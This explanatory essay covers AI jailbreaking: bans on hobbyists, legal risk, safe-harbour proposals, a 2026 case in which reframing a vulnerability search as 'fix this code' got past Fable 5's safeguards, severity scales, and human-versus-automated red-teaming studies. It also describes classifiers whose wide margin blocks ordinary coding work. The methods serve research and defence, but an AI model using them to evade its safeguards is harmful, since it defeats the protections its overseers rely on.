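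Someone who downloads OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss and jailbreaks it on their own computer has no account for OpenAI to close, and OpenAI can't see the prompts. Jailbreaks also matter least on open-weight models, because anyone can train the refusals out of them.

OpenAI tells users that it deactivates accounts for violating its usage policies or its terms. The reasons it lists include sexual content, violence and self-harm, and scams. Sometimes it sends a warning first. *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* explains that OpenAI's systems may have detected a prompt or an output that conflicts with its rules. A jailbreaker testing a safeguard against bomb-making has to ask about bombs, which looks the same to an automated system, and often to a human reviewer, as a real attempt at misuse.

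Users can contest a deactivation, but they have to persuade the company that they meant no harm, and a transcript is poor evidence of that. In many jailbreaks, the user lies to the model about why they want the information. A reviewer who has read forty messages from someone pretending to be a toxicologist has little reason to believe that person's later claim to be a safety researcher.

Developers have banned hobbyist jailbreakers almost from the start. In May 2023 Fortune described hobbyists who posted funny or disturbing outputs on social media until a company banned them. Nobody seems to have counted how many accounts developers have closed for jailbreaking, or how many they have restored. The public cases involve people with an audience, whom companies are also most likely to reinstate.

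*Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (Marcus and Southen, 2024) showed that Midjourney's image generator would produce near-copies of film scenes. Southen, a film artist, ran the tests on his own Midjourney account. Midjourney banned him without refunding his subscription after he reported his first results, and banned him again after he opened a new account and reported more. He wasn't jailbreaking, since many of his prompts were short and plain. His case shows that a company can use its terms of service against somebody who embarrasses it, whether or not that was Midjourney's motive.

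A ban also does little to deter the people who worry developers most, because an anonymous user can open another account with a new email address and perhaps a new phone number. A researcher who works under her own name, or a programmer whose business depends on the company's models, has much more to lose, so if bans are the main penalty, they will discourage careful people first.

Even a banned jailbreaker may have helped the developer. Albert told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that Anthropic didn't train on customers' conversations by default, but could analyse those flagged by its trust and safety systems to enforce its policies and improve the models its trust and safety team used. Under that policy, Anthropic could use a hobbyist's failed attempts to improve its next filter without giving the hobbyist any bounty, contract or credit.

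### Reddit and X

Platforms can ban whole communities as well as individuals. r/ChatGPTJailbreak had over 229,000 members when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb, about 17 times as many as in late 2023. Visitors found a notice that the forum had violated Rule 8, which forbids breaking the site or interfering with its normal use. One user complained that the community had received no warning.

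That rule is an odd fit for a forum about getting around another company's filters, and Reddit's notice didn't explain it. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that the prompts might interfere with Reddit's data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, an opinion piece, calls the ban a deliberate attempt to discourage discussion, but cites no document, statement from Reddit or named source.

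A more mundane possibility is that the forum's posts may have interfered with Reddit's AI features, which read posts on the site. Some jailbreaks contain hidden characters or text written to hijack any language model that reads them. This is also speculation, but it fits the wording of the rule and doesn't require OpenAI or anyone else to have asked for the ban. RoboRhythms itself notes that Reddit removes most forums for breaking its own content policy rather than at a government's request. That doesn't rule out a request from a company, but there is no evidence of one.

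X changed its terms at about the same time. Pliny noticed that the version due to take effect on 15 January 2026 forbade "jailbreaking", "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" meant to override safety controls, and PiunikaWeb reported that users who broke the rule could lose their accounts. X has a more obvious interest than Reddit because the same company owns Grok, X's built-in chatbot. The new terms also class prompts and outputs as "content" that X may use to train Grok, so a user who breaks the rule by jailbreaking Grok on X also gives the company an example to train against.

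The rule seems aimed at people who attack X's own systems. It is less clear whether it also covers posting a jailbreak for Claude or ChatGPT, but Infobae reported that Pliny was still announcing new jailbreaks on X in June 2026, five months after the change.

PiunikaWeb said the two events looked like part of a coordinated effort by major platforms. The timing is only weak evidence of coordination, and the two companies did different things. Reddit removed a place where people discussed many companies' models, while X told its users not to attack its own models. Within hours of the Reddit ban, members were joining Discord servers, where their posts are harder for outsiders to read.

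### Can a jailbreaker get into legal trouble?

Breaking a website's terms is usually a matter between the user and the company. In the United States, the more serious risk is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to information on a computer doesn't break this law merely by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. The defendant was a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for money.

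A hobbyist using their own ChatGPT account seems to be in much the same position as that officer, though with better motives. But the judgment left people liable for getting into areas of a computer that are off limits to them, and a prosecutor could argue that a safety classifier marks out such an area. The argument seems strained, because the model writes each answer afresh rather than fetching it from a locked folder. Still, a hobbyist without a lawyer may not want to test the point in court.

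In 2022, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing for security flaws, and a jailbreak that makes a model print a recipe or a slur may not reveal one. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers and security groups asked for an exemption to protect people who study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI systems.

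The Librarian refused to grant the exemption. The Register accepted that the research was important but found that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, through terms of service and account suspensions, and not from section 1201, so an exemption would not have solved them. The decision did not rule that jailbreaking is illegal. Its reasoning suggests that many common techniques may fall outside the statute altogether and so need no exemption.

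### The Storm-2139 case

Two months later, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. The group did much more than write clever prompts, though the lawsuit is sometimes taken as a warning to jailbreakers. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected login credentials that Microsoft's customers had exposed online and used them to get into its Azure OpenAI service, through which businesses rent OpenAI's models. They altered the service's capabilities and resold access, along with instructions for producing harmful material. Buyers used this access to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

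Microsoft divided the network into those who made the tools, those who adapted and supplied them, and those who used them. It named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and a court order let it seize a website that the network relied on. Microsoft alleged violations of laws including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a racketeering law.

The group bypassed safeguards as part of the scheme, but the case would look much the same if it had resold stolen access to an ordinary online service. The group ran a business that profited from using customers' credentials, and there were victims in the images. Neither is true of a hobbyist who uses their own account and posts a screenshot.

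Microsoft also sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law that contains section 1201. This matters to hobbyists because a ruling that evading a content filter counts as circumvention could apply to people who have stolen nothing. This case is a poor test of that question, though, because it centres on stolen credentials, and a court could find against the defendants without deciding it.

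### Proposals for a safe harbour

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that developers remove these uncertainties by offering two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who follow certain rules. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would agree not to sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure policy. The technical one would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support.

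Developers give up little by promising not to sue, since they have rarely sued researchers anyway. Protecting accounts is harder, because if anybody can avoid suspension by claiming to do research, criminals will claim it too. Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers either let independent organisations such as universities decide who gets a protected account, or set up a transparent process for researchers to appeal suspensions.

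The choice between university vouching and an appeals process matters a great deal to hobbyists. A university can vouch for its own staff and students, but has little reason to take responsibility for someone it knows only by a username. Vouching would therefore protect academics but not most members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak. An appeals process could judge people by what they did, including whether they reported the flaw and stopped once they had shown that it existed. A pseudonymous jailbreaker could pass such a test, but would need better records than most hobbyists keep.

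The proposal also criticised developers' existing access programmes for being small and poorly funded, and for lacking independence because the developers chose the participants. Developers have a good argument for vetting people who receive unreleased models or models without safeguards, since a tester with early access to a dangerous model is a risk. The argument is much weaker for the public version of a chatbot, which criminals can already use.

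A year later, Longpre and a larger group that included security specialists extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that would cover far more than conventional security bugs and offer legal protection, and a central body to pass reports to every affected company. The central body would be especially useful for jailbreaks, because a prompt that works on one company's model often works on others.

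In January 2026 HackerOne, the company that runs Anthropic's bounties, published a safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, and waive terms of service that forbid it. HackerOne had offered a similar text for conventional security research since 2022, but testers couldn't be sure that it covered a model's behaviour as well as the software around it.

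The new text binds only the companies that adopt it, and covers only research they would accept as good faith. It should help a tester who finds a jailbreak, reports it and waits before publishing it. Someone who posts the prompt on X an hour after launch would struggle to claim its protection. They would still depend on the developer deciding that a ban or a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble, as developers usually have.

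## What happened when a jailbreak led the US government to restrict a model?

Developers usually decide for themselves how to respond to a jailbreak, but in June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models after researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic shut both models down for all customers, and Fable 5, the one built for the general public, stayed offline for almost three weeks. Pliny the Liberator had announced a different jailbreak of Fable 5 two days before the order, and some accounts have since confused the two jailbreaks.

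### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software. Fable 5 was available to everyone and passed requests in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

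Pliny announced on 10 June that Fable 5 had been "liberated". The following evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found another way past the model's safeguards. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House by phone. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

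Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. The written order arrived at 5:21 pm and barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 pm.

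The order did not mention American customers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. US export rules also treat giving a technology to a non-citizen inside the country as an export, so the order covered many of Anthropic's staff. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

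On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Pliny's claim was not the one the government acted on

Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents together to get useful answers from Fable 5 on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The evidence was screenshots and what Pliny presented as the model's system prompt. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, mentions lookalike characters and fictional framing among the methods, which hobbyists have used for years.

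Anthropic disputed the claim. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a spokesperson argued that Pliny had only bypassed the model's own refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, and had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. The company also checked recent usage and found no sign that truly dangerous material had got past those classifiers.

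Anthropic was using a narrow definition of "jailbreak". The term ordinarily includes getting a model to answer a question it was trained to refuse, even if the answer is harmless. Anthropic's stronger point was that the answers either didn't come from Fable 5 or contained only public information. If that is right, Pliny got past one layer of Fable 5's safeguards but gained little by doing so.

Anthropic, Axios and Kahn all trace the government's order to the Amazon report, but 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, named Pliny's viral post as the immediate cause. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote only that someone had bypassed the cyber restriction within days, and a reader credited Pliny in a comment. Other companies also called officials. Nobody has published what they said, so one of them may have brought up Pliny's post, but there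 is no evidence that any did.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounties, has given the fullest account of the Amazon report. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it.

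The researchers collected open-source code with known security flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable 5 complied. Finally, in several manual steps, they turned Fable 5's output into scripts that tested the repairs.

This worked because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Anyone who compares the repaired code with the original can see where the flaws were, so a request for repairs can reveal the same information as a request for vulnerabilities. The method resembles the hobbyists' practice of recasting a forbidden request as a harmless one, but the Amazon researchers didn't need a fictional character or a cipher.

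Anthropic's account of 30 June says that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. That is more worrying than Moussouris's account, which mentions only scripts for testing patches. The two may well be describing the same thing, because the obvious way to test a patch is to try the attack again. On an unpatched system, the same script would show that the attack succeeds.

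### Was the order justified?

Anthropic's main defence was that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same attack demonstration. On the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence and warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry.

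Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed any safeguard. Programmers need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and check the repair, and in her view Fable 5 was doing that. She had also dealt with overly broad export controls before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between countries on controlling exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added rules on "intrusion software" that also covered people who report vulnerabilities. She spent years in the US expert group that negotiated exemptions for them.

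About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at finding flaws and that other models had been finding them since the previous year. They hadn't read the Amazon report, so their letter is better evidence for Anthropic's claim about other models' abilities than for any claim about what Amazon found. Moussouris had read the report, but Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer. In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) reproduced, she said the company was not paying her.

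The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, had dismissed the finding as isolated, and could have avoided the order if it had fixed the problem or paused access. This is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic source's account of a 90-minute deadline and an unexplained threat. Kahn found it unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic about the technique, so outsiders can't tell how long Anthropic had to respond.

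An administration official also told Axios that the order covered only Anthropic because no other company had a model as capable as Mythos, so the official did not regard their models as national security threats. This is the best argument for the order. Fable 5 has Mythos's abilities behind its safeguards, so a hole in them could matter more than the same hole in a weaker model's safeguards.

The researchers in the Amazon test used flaws that were already known or that they had planted, so it isn't surprising that weaker models could find them too. The government had more reason to worry about whether the same request would get Fable 5 to find flaws in unfamiliar code that weaker models would miss. The Amazon test could not settle that question, and neither side appears to have published a test of it. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities",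 but this describes what happened in the report, not what a determined attacker could have done next.

Even so, the order was a drastic response to an open question. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had already developed a jailbreak of the model for single exchanges within hours, then extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so the institute's technique presumably worked on a limited range of requests. In April, the institute had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, and the US government did not restrict that model.

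There is also a theoretical reason not to demand perfect safeguards. Resilient Cyber describes a peer-reviewed proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. Some safeguards can still be stronger than others, because a prompt that gets through may be extremely hard to find. But if the government withdrew every model that somebody could jailbreak, it would eventually have to withdraw all of them.

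One person familiar with the dispute told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". An official said any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Techzine, a European technology site, reported that OpenAI then held back its GPT-5.6 models for a staggered release, apparently because the Fable 5 case had alarmed it.

### The new classifier and the safety margin

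Anthropic responded with the retrained classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When a request triggers the classifier, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic added that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, had examined the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong".

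Anthropic hasn't published how many cases it tested or how much their wording differed from the report's. If 1% of attempts got through, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, though Anthropic's monitoring might catch them first.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 is also odd, because Anthropic had just reported that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Someone who repeated the Amazon test after the fix might get similar help from the weaker model. The new classifier would help more with harder code, where Fable 5 might find flaws Opus 4.8 would miss.

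Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was right about the second point, since the new classifier produces more false positives in ordinary coding work. Whether she was right about the first depends on how well the classifier handles rewordings.

Anthropic had made Fable 5 cautious even before the repair, by giving its classifiers an unusually large safety margin. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits the first, which includes requests to write ransomware or sabotage a power supply. It also blocks the second, "high-risk dual use", which includes writing an exploit or breaking into a system. Security testers have legitimate reasons to make these requests, but Anthropic can't yet limit them to people it has verified. The third group, "low-risk dual use",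 includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. The fourth is benign work, such as debugging code or reading logs.

The safety margin covers many low-risk requests and some benign ones, so a request has to look clearly safe to pass. A jailbreak that gets a request in this margin past the safeguards may still be far from enabling serious harm. Anthropic puts all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this category.

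The wider margin interferes with ordinary work. The open letter's signatories recalled that security professionals joked on launch day about how aggressive Fable 5's protections were. Resilient Cyber reported that after the model returned, its author asked it for recent research on jailbreaks and was diverted to Opus 4.8.

People outside Anthropic also cannot easily check whether a jailbreak stayed within the margin. Most of the Amazon findings fit the low-risk group, since other models could find the same flaws. The one exploit in the report fits less well, because Anthropic's list puts exploit development in the high-risk group. The list makes an exception for what other models can also do, but only for finding vulnerabilities, so the exception would not cover this exploit even if Anthropic's small model could write it. By these published categories, the exploit looks like more than a minor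 intrusion into the margin.

### Why Amazon got a faster response than Pliny

The case shows that a jailbreak from outside a company can change its product very quickly. Anthropic withdrew two models within about a day of Amazon's call and had a new classifier less than three weeks later. The case doesn't show that a hobbyist could have had the same effect. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models through its cloud service, and Amazon's chief executive can call the White House. Anthropic responded to Pliny's post with a statement to a reporter and a review of usage records, and has not announced any change to its safeguards as a result.

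Amazon also had better evidence. Its researchers knew which flaws were in the planted code, so they could check the model's answers, and Anthropic could repeat the test on other models. Pliny's main evidence was screenshots. A hobbyist with a report as careful as Amazon's might have got Anthropic's attention, but the Commerce Department seems very unlikely to have acted on it the next day.

Politics may also have contributed. The administration and Anthropic had been fighting for some time over what the company's models could do and who could use them. Kahn, citing Axios, reported that a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". It also didn't help that Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity chief whom President Trump had fired, vouched for her analysis. None of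 this shows whether the Amazon technique was dangerous.

Anthropic has since promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to let officials test the safeguards it builds in response. Hobbyists' reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks through Anthropic's new HackerOne programme might therefore reach officials, but Anthropic will decide which are significant enough to pass on.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

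When the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. It published an early version in July as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale has five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below it.

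Raters can raise the band that the four scores add up to, but they can't lower it. The table shows how the four axes would apply to a prompt posted on X.

| Axis | What it measures | Score for a prompt posted on X |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Depends on what the model produces |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack it works on | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability |
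| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | High if the prompt works almost at once, lower if it needs skill and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | The maximum |

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 (informational) without further assessment. A prompt that a million people have seen on X would still get that rating if it unlocked nothing that existing tools couldn't do. If it did unlock something new, publication would make the rating more severe, especially if anyone could paste the prompt in and get a working attack. This applies only if the post contains the technique, since a screenshot of a model's answer shows that a jailbreak exists but not how to repeat it.

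Raters also have to judge the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model lists twenty flaws and only two are real, an attacker still needs enough expertise to identify those two, so the capability gain is lower. Skill at prompting is scored separately, under ease of weaponisation. Pliny's method of using several agents might score high for capability gain but low for ease of weaponisation if only experts could make it work.

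Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to discover the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious, because it would have given the attacker a way into a vast number of systems. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

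Both of June's jailbreaks would apparently be CJS-0 on Anthropic's account of them. Anthropic judged that Pliny's answers contained only public information, and that weaker models could match everything in the Amazon report. The finding that led the government to restrict two models would thus get the lowest rating on a scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards. Uplift is a sensible thing to measure, but the rating would depend almost entirely on tests that Anthropic ran itself.

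Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools also means that its rating can fall because another developer's safeguards are weak. In July, FAR.AI tested four leading models with 1,500 attacks each, built from publicly documented techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* reports no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of less than $300 to find the first on either. If one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, attackers can use that model, so jailbreaks of equally powerful models add little. Their ratings would fall towards zero even though attackers in general had become more dangerous.

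### Criticism of the scale, and its successor

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber considers this a reasonable start but warns that CVSS has worked badly for companies that used it to decide which flaws to fix first. A CVSS score measures how bad a flaw could be, but doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected system matters. The US government has since stopped using those scores to set deadlines for its agencies to fix flaws.

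According to the newsletter, Anthropic's four axes have a similar gap. The same jailbreak may embarrass a shop if used on its customer service chatbot, but could shut down a company if used on an agent that controls its servers. The draft allows raters to raise a score for such reasons but doesn't ask them to consider what the jailbroken model can access.

He also objects to developers owning the scale that rates their own products, and would prefer to move the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general, and he acknowledges that he is biased as a founding member of that project. Anthropic and several other large technology companies are also represented in the project, so moving the work to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

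A few days before Anthropic announced its scale, CNAS suggested a different arrangement, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on several companies' models and rate them. Such testing would have helped in June, when Anthropic was the main source for the claim that weaker models could do the same. CNAS also proposed rating a jailbreak's depth, which is whether it works for one question, a long conversation or an extended task the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's scale doesn't measure depth, though a jailbreak that fails after one answer is much less useful for a cyberattack than one that keeps working.

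Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that narrow jailbreaks can still be dangerous in high-risk fields, and give the Fable 5 case as an example. Anthropic's draft partly allows for this, because raters can raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if its output is dangerous enough. But they don't have to, and a developer rating its own model has a reason not to.

Techzine doubted that the scale would spread. OpenAI was not among the partners, and Chinese developers have little reason to follow an American scheme. The site also warned that Anthropic could gain a lasting advantage by writing rules that its competitors would later have to follow.

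The first of those objections soon weakened. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware called Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" to it, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's framework. The Forum's framework also covers cybersecurity and has four axes, two for severity and two for likelihood, each scored from 0 to 3. A prompt that anyone can look up and use still gets the maximum score for ease of discovery.

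The Forum gives a jailbreak 3 for capability gain if it lets the model carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could without safeguards. To get 3 for scope, a jailbreak must work in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign. Developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores zero through their usual policies and security ratings.

Capability gain also sets upper and lower limits on the final rating, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools can't score highly just because it is easy to find. The Forum is still an association of the companies whose models it would rate, so the objection about independence remains unanswered. The Forum is taking comments on the framework until 21 December and advises people not to rely on it before then.

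## Do hobbyists find stronger attacks than researchers do?

Nobody seems to have given forum jailbreakers and researchers the same model and compared what they found. The closest studies, from 2024 and 2025, compared paid red teamers or contest entrants with attack software, and the people usually did better. In 2026, software began to break some of the best-guarded systems too, although it needed hundreds of thousands of queries.

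### How people search and how software searches

A hobbyist working by hand usually holds a conversation and uses each reply to choose the next message. After a refusal, they may have to judge whether to back off, change the framing, or return to the request later.

Researchers have mostly tried to automate the search. In a 2023 preprint, Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a short string of text to a harmful request and repeatedly edits the string. In each round, the software uses the model's internals to estimate which edits would make a compliant reply more likely, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. The finished string often looks like gibberish. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), GCG uses 256,000 queries, in 500 rounds of 512, to produce a string of only 20 tokens.

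GCG needs the model's weights, so an attacker can't run it directly on ChatGPT or Claude. They can instead look for a string on an open-weight model and try it on other models, which sometimes works. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that attackers found on small open-weight models and then used on leading commercial systems.

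Another approach, used in PAIR, has one language model rewrite prompts to attack another. It needs only the target's replies, and its prompts resemble ones a person might write. Researchers can also train the attacking model by rewarding it whenever a prompt brings the target closer to giving a forbidden answer.

Nasr and colleagues describe all these methods, including the manual one, as the same loop, in which the attacker proposes a prompt, scores the result, and keeps and revises the most promising attempts. Software can repeat this loop thousands of times for very little money, while people are slower but tend to propose better prompts.

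Many researchers expected automated attacks to beat human ones, because automated attacks had already succeeded against image classifiers. An algorithm can change a pixel very slightly, measure whether the classifier's confidence has dropped, and repeat this until the attack succeeds. Words can't be changed in such small steps, and replacing just one can alter a model's behaviour a great deal and in ways that are hard to predict. Nasr and colleagues call the existing automated attacks slow and expensive, and write that expert humans "routinely" outperform them. Nasr and one of those colleagues, Carlini, also co-wrote the GCG preprint, so they had no obvious reason to disparage automated attacks.

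### Half an hour each against four defences

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a Scale AI preprint, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested people and software on the same requests. Riley Goodside, one of the hobbyists who turned professional, was a co-author.

Li and colleagues tested four defences that researchers had built on the same small Llama model, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. For each request, a red teamer had up to 30 minutes to get a full answer through an ordinary chat window. If that person only partly succeeded, someone else started from scratch, and a third person could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. GPT-4o then checked the answers that reviewers had approved. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and counted a request as a success if any of them worked.

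Li and colleagues could test both human and automated attacks on three of the four defences. On those three, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the automated attacks combined. On the fourth, a closed system from Gray Swan called Cygnet, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Cygnet's developers had reported 0% for every automated attack they tried, but Li and colleagues couldn't repeat those attacks and warn against comparing the two figures directly. Successful human attacks took about 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

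Cygnet also illustrates why a developer shouldn't rely on automated tests to choose between defences. Compared with one of the other three defences, it had resisted automated attacks better, but people broke it more often.

The comparison partly favored the human attackers, because they could spread an attack over several messages, while every automated attack had to work in a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench used more than one message, so some of the human advantage may have come from the multi-message format. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, a published automated attack that also works over several messages, because its code wasn't yet available. But two of the automated attacks could use the models' internals, which the people couldn't see. The people also cost far more than the automated attacks. Li and colleagues say that their results are not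 "a declaration that human red teaming is superior".

Their red teamers weren't typical hobbyists either. The vast majority had tested at least three leading language models before their release. All were American or Canadian, spoke English as a first language and had a degree. They probably had more in common with the vetted members of BT6 than with most people on r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

Like many hobbyists, most of them knew little biology. In a separate test, they tried to recover biosecurity knowledge that researchers had attempted to remove from a model. They struggled to do this in 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues lifted the limit and let them spend 240 hours in total on 43 questions. They still beat the combined software by 25.6 points, but succeeded less often than against any of the four HarmBench defences. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need expertise in a field to extract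 highly technical knowledge about it. If so, hobbyists will need more than skill at prompting to extract the most dangerous material.

### Five hundred contestants against an algorithm

Part of the problem may have been that researchers weren't trying very hard. They often tested a new defence with a fixed list of old prompts or an off-the-shelf attack that nobody had adapted to it. A real attacker can study a defence before deciding how to break it. These tests left out that advantage, which the title of *The Attacker Moves Second* refers to.

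Nasr and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. For one type of attack, they gave the attacking model the methods section of the paper that described the defence. Their preprint reports success rates above 90% against most of the 12, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

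Only two of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks. One adds a protective prompt to the conversation, and software broke it 98% of the time. The other, Circuit Breakers, alters the model through training, and software broke it every time. Well-adapted software was enough to break both defences, and no human red teamer attacked either.

The other ten defences were designed to stop prompt injection, which was also the subject of the human contest. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by writing text to plant in material that an AI agent would read, such as a calendar entry. They tried to make the agent do something its user hadn't asked for. Contestants beat all 40 challenges, even though the organisers hid the models' names and didn't tell them whether a defence was in place.

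Nasr and colleagues could compare the contestants with an automated search in 29 scenarios, each a combination of model, task and defence. In the search, one language model kept rewriting promising attacks and another scored them, up to a limit of 800 queries. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios and the contestants in all of them.

That 100% is for the whole crowd, because a scenario counted as a human success if any contestant succeeded, and hundreds might have tried. Even if each contestant had only a 5% chance, 100 of them trying independently would have about a 99.4% chance of at least one success. The software had only one run at each scenario. Nasr and colleagues think several runs would have helped it considerably, because its results varied a lot between runs.

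The gap nearly disappears when the software is compared with one person at a time. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the software, and the other two did worse than it. Even this comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

Similarly, the average hobbyist may be no better than a decent algorithm, even if the community as a whole is better.

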